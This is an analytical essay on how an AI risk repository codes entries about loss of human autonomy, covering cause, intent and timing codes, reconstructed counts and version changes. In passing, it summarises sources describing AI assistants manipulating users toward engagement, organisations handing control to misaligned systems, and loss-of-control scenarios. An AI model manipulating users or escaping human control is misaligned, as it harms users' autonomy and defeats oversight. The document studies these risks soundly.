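Slattery and colleagues cite eight documents in their long description of 5.2, and all eight were in the 2024 version. The 2026 paper reprints the description and adds nothing from the 14 documents that were added to the subdomain between the two versions, although those 14 supply more than half of the 42 entries in PromptRiskDB.

The part of the description about individuals already covers delegation, skills and life choices, and the added documents don't seem to change it much. It leaves out sycophancy and frictionless companionship, but those come from Gabriel and colleagues, whose report the team had from the start. The part about organisations and society would gain more. Chin would supply the missing step between unemployment and autonomy, and the UK government entry would supply examples of organisations that already rely on flawed systems.

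The most useful addition might be Li and colleagues' map of generative AI risks, which is based on real-world incidents and has three entries under 5.2. The description mostly covers what may happen as AI improves, so a few documented cases would help readers judge how much of it has begun.

### Prominent frameworks with no entry

Some of the best-known documents in the repository have no entries under 5.2. These include the three taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They also include *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote with Woodside a year after their paper on enfeeblement. Slattery and colleagues list the repository's 20 most cited documents, and only five of them have entries under 5.2 (Nah, Shelby, Solaiman and the two by Wirtz).

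Each entry gets only one subdomain, so a concern about autonomy can easily be coded under another. The codes are therefore not enough to conclude that the leading authors don't regard loss of autonomy as a major risk. PromptRiskDB reproduces another entry from Gabriel and colleagues, about people who become emotionally dependent on an assistant and may "defer decisions to their highly trusted AI assistant entirely". Gabriel and colleagues add that this undermines the user's autonomy even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, but the team coded the entry under 5.1.

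In another entry from the same report, also in PromptRiskDB, Gabriel and colleagues write that benefiting from an assistant's decisions "necessarily means delegating some degree of agency" to an automated system. The team put this entry under malicious actors because Gabriel and colleagues go on to discuss how delegation creates a new form of malicious use. Both decisions are defensible, and neither affects whether the report counts towards 5.2, because it has seven other entries there. But a document with only one such passage would drop out of the count if that passage were coded elsewhere.

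This may well have happened to some of the missing frameworks. Weidinger and colleagues' concern about false beliefs and autonomy, for instance, belongs in 3.1. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* has entries under 6.4, on competitive dynamics, and its passage about companies ceding control to keep up with rivals could reasonably go there. The 34% figure is therefore best treated as a minimum for the share of documents that raise the concern in some form. It overstates the share that are mainly about people losing control of decisions, since it includes IBM's entry on deepfakes.

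### Work devoted to this risk alone

If the team applies the repository's rule against documents on a single category of risk, it also excludes the most detailed work on autonomy, such as Prunkl's later article *Human Autonomy at Risk?* (2024). Prunkl distinguishes AI systems that take on the role of an agent from those that people use as tools, and concludes that no single measure will address all the concerns about autonomy. The distinction would be useful within 5.2, which includes both assistants that make choices for their users and software that companies use to make choices about other people.

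*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the other example, draws on real conversations with AI assistants, a kind of evidence that most of the 25 documents lack. It is a large-scale study and describes itself as the first systematic one to look for patterns of disempowerment. It found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's values, and users who appeared to follow these scripts word for word. Some users also treated the AI as an authority figure. A conversation can't fully show what someone did afterward, but these users seemed to be delegating key decisions much as the definition of 5.2 describes.

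## How risks under 5.2 are coded by cause, intent and timing

For half of the entries under 5.2, the reviewers chose neither Human nor AI as the cause. No other subdomain has such a large share of Other codes for entity. The nearest is 3.2, pollution of the information ecosystem, with 41%. Slattery and colleagues give these figures in the March 2026 version:

| Variable | Level | 5.1 | 5.2 | 7.1 | Whole database |
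|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 45% | 26% | 8% | 38% |
| | AI | 23% | 24% | 74% | 42% |
| | Other | 32% | 50% | 18% | about 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 12% | 13% | 52% | 35% |
| | Unintentional | 58% | 39% | 14% | 35% |
| | Other | 30% | 48% | 34% | about 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 0% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | 88% | 67% | 33% | 62% |
| | Other | 12% | 33% | 48% | 25% |

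(The two approximate figures are what remains after subtracting the named levels from 100%.)

The most common combination of cause and intent in subdomain 5.2 is Other with Other. Only 4% of its entries combine AI with Intentional, so few frameworks present lost autonomy as something an AI system intends. In 7.1, on AI systems that act against human goals, 51% of entries have that combination, and the risk is usually a system pursuing a goal of its own. In 5.1, on overreliance, the most common combination is Human with Unintentional (38%), which fits a user who trusts a chatbot too much.

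Subdomain 5.2 has no pre-deployment entries, which makes sense because people can't hand decisions to a system that nobody is using yet. But a flaw that developers build in early can count as pre-deployment. The team's example, from a draft of the taxonomy, was bad code that creates vulnerabilities in a model. An entry about developers deciding to optimise an assistant for engagement might also have qualified.

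### Working out the counts

Slattery and colleagues also break down each subdomain by entity and intent together, but they publish only percentages. For 5.2, the counts can be worked out from these. The smallest combination has 2% of the entries. If that is a single entry, the total must be between 41 and 66, and only 46 and 54 in that range reproduce every published percentage. The total would then be 46, because 54 is 3.6% of the 1,506 entries with a domain code, which rounds to 4%, and the published share for 5.2 is 3%.

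| Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 (7%) | 7 (15%) | 2 (4%) | 12 (26%) |
| AI | 2 (4%) | 5 (11%) | 4 (9%) | 11 (24%) |
| Other | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) | 16 (35%) | 23 (50%) |
| Total | 6 (13%) | 18 (39%) | 22 (48%) | 46 |

These counts are reconstructed, not published, and some of the differences between them are small. Recoding one entry would move a share by about two points, and the gap between 26% human and 24% AI is exactly one entry.

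The copy at PromptRiskDB provides a rough check on the reconstructed counts. Of its 42 entries under 5.2, 5 are coded intentional, 18 unintentional and 19 Other, which is close to the reconstructed 6, 18 and 22. The timing codes match less closely. The copy has 26 post-deployment entries and 16 coded Other, while the reconstruction has 31 and 15. Missing entries can't explain why the copy has one more Other than the reconstruction, so either one code differs between the copy and the published table or the reconstruction is slightly off.

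### What "Other" can mean

The definition of 5.2 includes two routes to a loss of agency. Delegation points to Human as the causal entity, and decisions that a system makes point to AI. A source that describes both is coded as Other. An almost even split between Human and AI, with a large remainder, is therefore roughly what one would expect.

The remainder also includes entries whose sources don't make the cause clear. The *Patterns* paper extended the main definition of Other to include risks that arise from interaction between humans and AI. Its supplementary notes and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website still use the older definition, under which Other means some other reason or an ambiguous one. The 50% therefore can't be divided into risks that people and AI systems cause together and risks with no specified cause. The new wording doesn't seem to have caused the high share, which was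 already 50% in 2024.

An early draft of the Causal Taxonomy would have allowed the division because it had separate "Both" and "Unclear" levels for cause, intent and timing. After a first round of coding, the reviewers replaced cause with actor and proposed the levels AI, Human, and "Other and Ambiguous" to make room for causes that were neither human nor AI, such as the aliens mentioned in one source framework. This was a reasonable fix for a rare problem, but for 5.2 it merged the "Both" and "Unclear" groups, which would have been much more useful apart.

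### Contested, complex or vague

Slattery and colleagues name 5.2 as one of four subdomains without a consistent cause, along with compromised privacy, overreliance and governance failure. They suggest that the literature on these risks is more contested and less coherent than the literature on other risks, or that the risks themselves are more complex. Another possibility is that many source texts are too short or vague to code.

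Seventeen of the 46 entries have both a named entity and a named intent. Ten of these are coded as caused by people and seven by AI, while twelve are coded as unintentional and five as intentional. The entries differ somewhat on who or what causes the loss, and less on whether anyone expected it. These differences may not mean that the literature is contested. In the hiring example, one author could write about the manager and another about the applicants without either thinking the other is wrong.

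There is better evidence for vagueness. Of the 23 entries with Other for entity, 16 also have Other for intent, compared with only 6 of the 23 that name an entity. If the two codes were unrelated, about 11 entries would have Other for both. An author who writes a one-line description is likely to leave out both the cause and the intent, which would produce this clustering. (So would a risk with several causes, if the people and systems involved had different aims.)

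The codes also cluster by document. In PromptRiskDB's copy, the taxonomies by Li, Abercrombie and Uuk supply 9 of the 42 entries under 5.2, but 8 of the 19 whose intent is coded as Other. Slattery and colleagues observe that frameworks organised around harms tend not to explore their causes, and Abercrombie's is explicitly a taxonomy of harms. Some of these Other codes may therefore reflect the type of source document more than anything about autonomy.

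Vagueness can't easily explain why 5.2 differs so much from the rest of the database, though, because the same kinds of framework supply the other subdomains, where the entity is coded as Other much less often. Specific texts can also be coded as Other. PromptRiskDB lists Other as the entity for Nah and colleagues' entry on lost skills, presumably because users' habits and the system's recommendations both contribute.

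A 2024 report led by Bengio attributes loss-of-control scenarios to "a combination of social and technical factors", including pressure to delegate decisions and the limits of current techniques for influencing AI behaviour. The team placed this entry under 7.1, but PromptRiskDB lists it as Other for both entity and intent, the most common combination in 5.2. Its account of the cause has more than one part but is not especially vague.

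So the suggested explanation of complexity probably accounts for a good deal of the 50%, and short source texts probably also explain many of the entries that lack an intent. The explanation with the least support is "contested".

Inconsistent coding may also contribute. Kumar and Singh's entry and Nah and colleagues' entry are both about people relying on AI too much and losing skills. PromptRiskDB lists the first as caused by AI, with Other intent and post-deployment timing, and the second as unintentional, with Other for both cause and timing. The texts aren't identical, but it is hard to see why such similar concerns should differ on all three variables. Nobody has tested the coding with outsiders.

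### Coding a handover of control

How a risk is coded can depend heavily on which sentence in an entry the reviewer treats as the risk. One example is the UK government entry on handing control to misaligned systems, available in full on PromptRiskDB as *Humans might increasingly hand over control to misaligned AI systems*. Besides the recommendation algorithms mentioned earlier, the entry cites medical algorithms that have misdiagnosed US patients and recommended incorrect prescriptions.

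The entity is Human. This code depends on whose decision or action causes the risk, and both the title and the last sentence point to people handing over control. The examples all describe AI systems making mistakes, so a reviewer who gave them more weight could choose AI, or Other because both people and AI contribute. Human seems the best choice because the mistakes alone wouldn't transfer control to anyone.

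Intent is coded as Unintentional, which is harder to settle. The reviewer evidently took the risk to be the harm that follows when organisations hand over control. The text describes this harm as unexpected. But organisations hand over control on purpose, because the systems are cheaper or at least as effective as people. Another reviewer could reasonably take the handover itself to be the risk and code it as Intentional, which the repository defines as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal.

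The timing is coded as Other, which is the most doubtful of the three codes. The text opens with organisations "already deploying" the systems, and every example involves a system in use, so Post-deployment looks like the more natural choice. The reviewer may have been thinking of misalignment that arises during development, or of handovers still to come. Changing the code to Post-deployment would raise the post-deployment share in the reconstruction from 67% to 70%.

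### Coding a loss of self-direction

Gabriel and colleagues' entry on self-actualisation is coded differently, as AI, Intentional and Post-deployment. In the text at PromptRiskDB's *Self-Actualisation Harms*, they describe an assistant that manipulates users into losing control over their future. Small changes in behaviour can add up, and it may be hard to tell whether a system is learning what users prefer or steering them towards whatever increases engagement. They also describe people who rely heavily on assistants and "relinquish personal agency" by trusting them with important choices.

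The opening supports coding the entity as AI, because the assistant does the manipulating. In the later passage, people give up agency themselves, which is the delegation route. Under the team's rule for mixed causes, a reviewer who gave the two passages equal weight should choose Other. Coding it as AI is defensible if the first sentence states the main risk and the rest elaborates on it.

The Intentional code is more debatable. Steering users is an expected outcome for a system that pursues engagement, but losing control over one's life is a further consequence, and nothing in the text indicates that the system or its developers expect it. Gabriel and colleagues stress how difficult it is to tell steering from learning. This would support Unintentional or Other. The repository defines intent by expected outcomes, but the reviewer may have relied on the ordinary meaning of "manipulation",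 which implies intent.

The timing is the easy part. Everything in the entry happens while people are using an assistant, so almost any reviewer would choose Post-deployment.

If a second reviewer changed both the entity and the intent to Other, AI's share in the reconstruction would fall from 24% to 22%, and the Other-with-Other group would grow from 16 entries to 17. This would barely affect the overall picture, but it would matter more to someone looking for intentional harms by AI systems, because that group has only two entries.

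### Which humans?

A Human code doesn't show which people are responsible. In the UK government entry, the responsible people are the organisations that hand over control. Another entry from Gabriel and colleagues, *Generating material dependence without adequate commitment to user needs*, is also coded as Human, Unintentional and Post-deployment in PromptRiskDB's copy, but its advice is that developers should make sure they are competent to meet users' needs, for example by working with experts, or not build the technology.

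This limits one use that Slattery and colleagues propose for the codes. They suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions through training requirements and risks from AI actions through technical standards. For 5.2, that advice leaves out the half of the entries coded as neither human nor AI. Even among the 12 entries coded as human, training a hospital's staff to keep control of their decisions would do little to stop a company from building dependence into its product.

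Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that attributing each risk to either humans or AI is a simplification, because many risks emerge from the interaction between them. They make a similar point about timing, since developers now monitor and retrain models after release, often in continuous cycles. For example, an assistant that keeps adapting to its user has no clear boundary between development and use.

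### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The 2024 percentages for 5.2 are consistent with a total of 22 entries, slightly fewer than the published 4% share implies, presumably because some entries had a domain code but no causal codes. The last column of the table shows the 2026 counts minus the 2024 counts.

| Variable | Level | 2024 | 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 6 (27%) | 12 (26%) | 6 |
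| | AI | 5 (23%) | 11 (24%) | 6 |
| | Other | 11 (50%) | 23 (50%) | 12 |
| Intent | Intentional | 4 (18%) | 6 (13%) | 2 |
| | Unintentional | 6 (27%) | 18 (39%) | 12 |
| | Other | 12 (55%) | 22 (48%) | 10 |
| Timing | Post-deployment | 19 (86%) | 31 (67%) | 12 |
| | Other | 3 (14%) | 15 (33%) | 12 |

The entity shares hardly changed even though the number of entries more than doubled, so the mixture of causes is not specific to the first 43 documents. Unintentional overtook Other as the most common intent among the added entries, but the numbers are small enough that a few close coding decisions could have produced the change.

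Timing changed the most, with the post-deployment share falling by 19 percentage points while the pre-deployment share stayed at zero. The entries in PromptRiskDB suggest that the fall is due to documents added after the first version. Of the 24 entries from those documents, 13 have Other for timing, compared with 3 of the 18 from documents in the first version. Several of the later documents deal with systemic or catastrophic risks, such as a gradual loss of control, which may have no obvious starting date.

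### The same codes applied to real incidents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also applies both taxonomies to reported incidents. Its AI Incident Tracker classifies reports from the public AI Incident Database, using a language-model pipeline built by the company Arcola AI. The Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the number of classified incidents as 1,600. Readers can sort the tracker's chart by subdomain, but the findings listed beside it don't include a count for 5.2.

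The incidents have a very different causal profile from the entries in 5.2. An earlier summary in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classed 51% of incidents as intentional, compared with 13% of 5.2's entries. Systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of all reported incidents, and the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Such incidents have a victim and a date, and often a culprit, so they are relatively easy to report. Reporting is voluntary, and missing a few scams matters less here than missing whole kinds of harm that nobody would think to report.

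The tracker rates each incident's severity in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledges that rating incidents one at a time misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. Much of the harm under 5.2 builds up this way. A rejected job applicant who can't get a person to reconsider could file a report. But if someone lets an AI assistant make a small decision every day for ten years, there is no particular day to report, and each decision would rate as Negligible even if the person could no longer manage without the assistant.

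The same problem probably affects Domain 6, which covers socioeconomic and environmental harms. An older page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker shows no more than three of these incidents in any year, although about three-quarters of the repository's source frameworks include Domain 6 risks.
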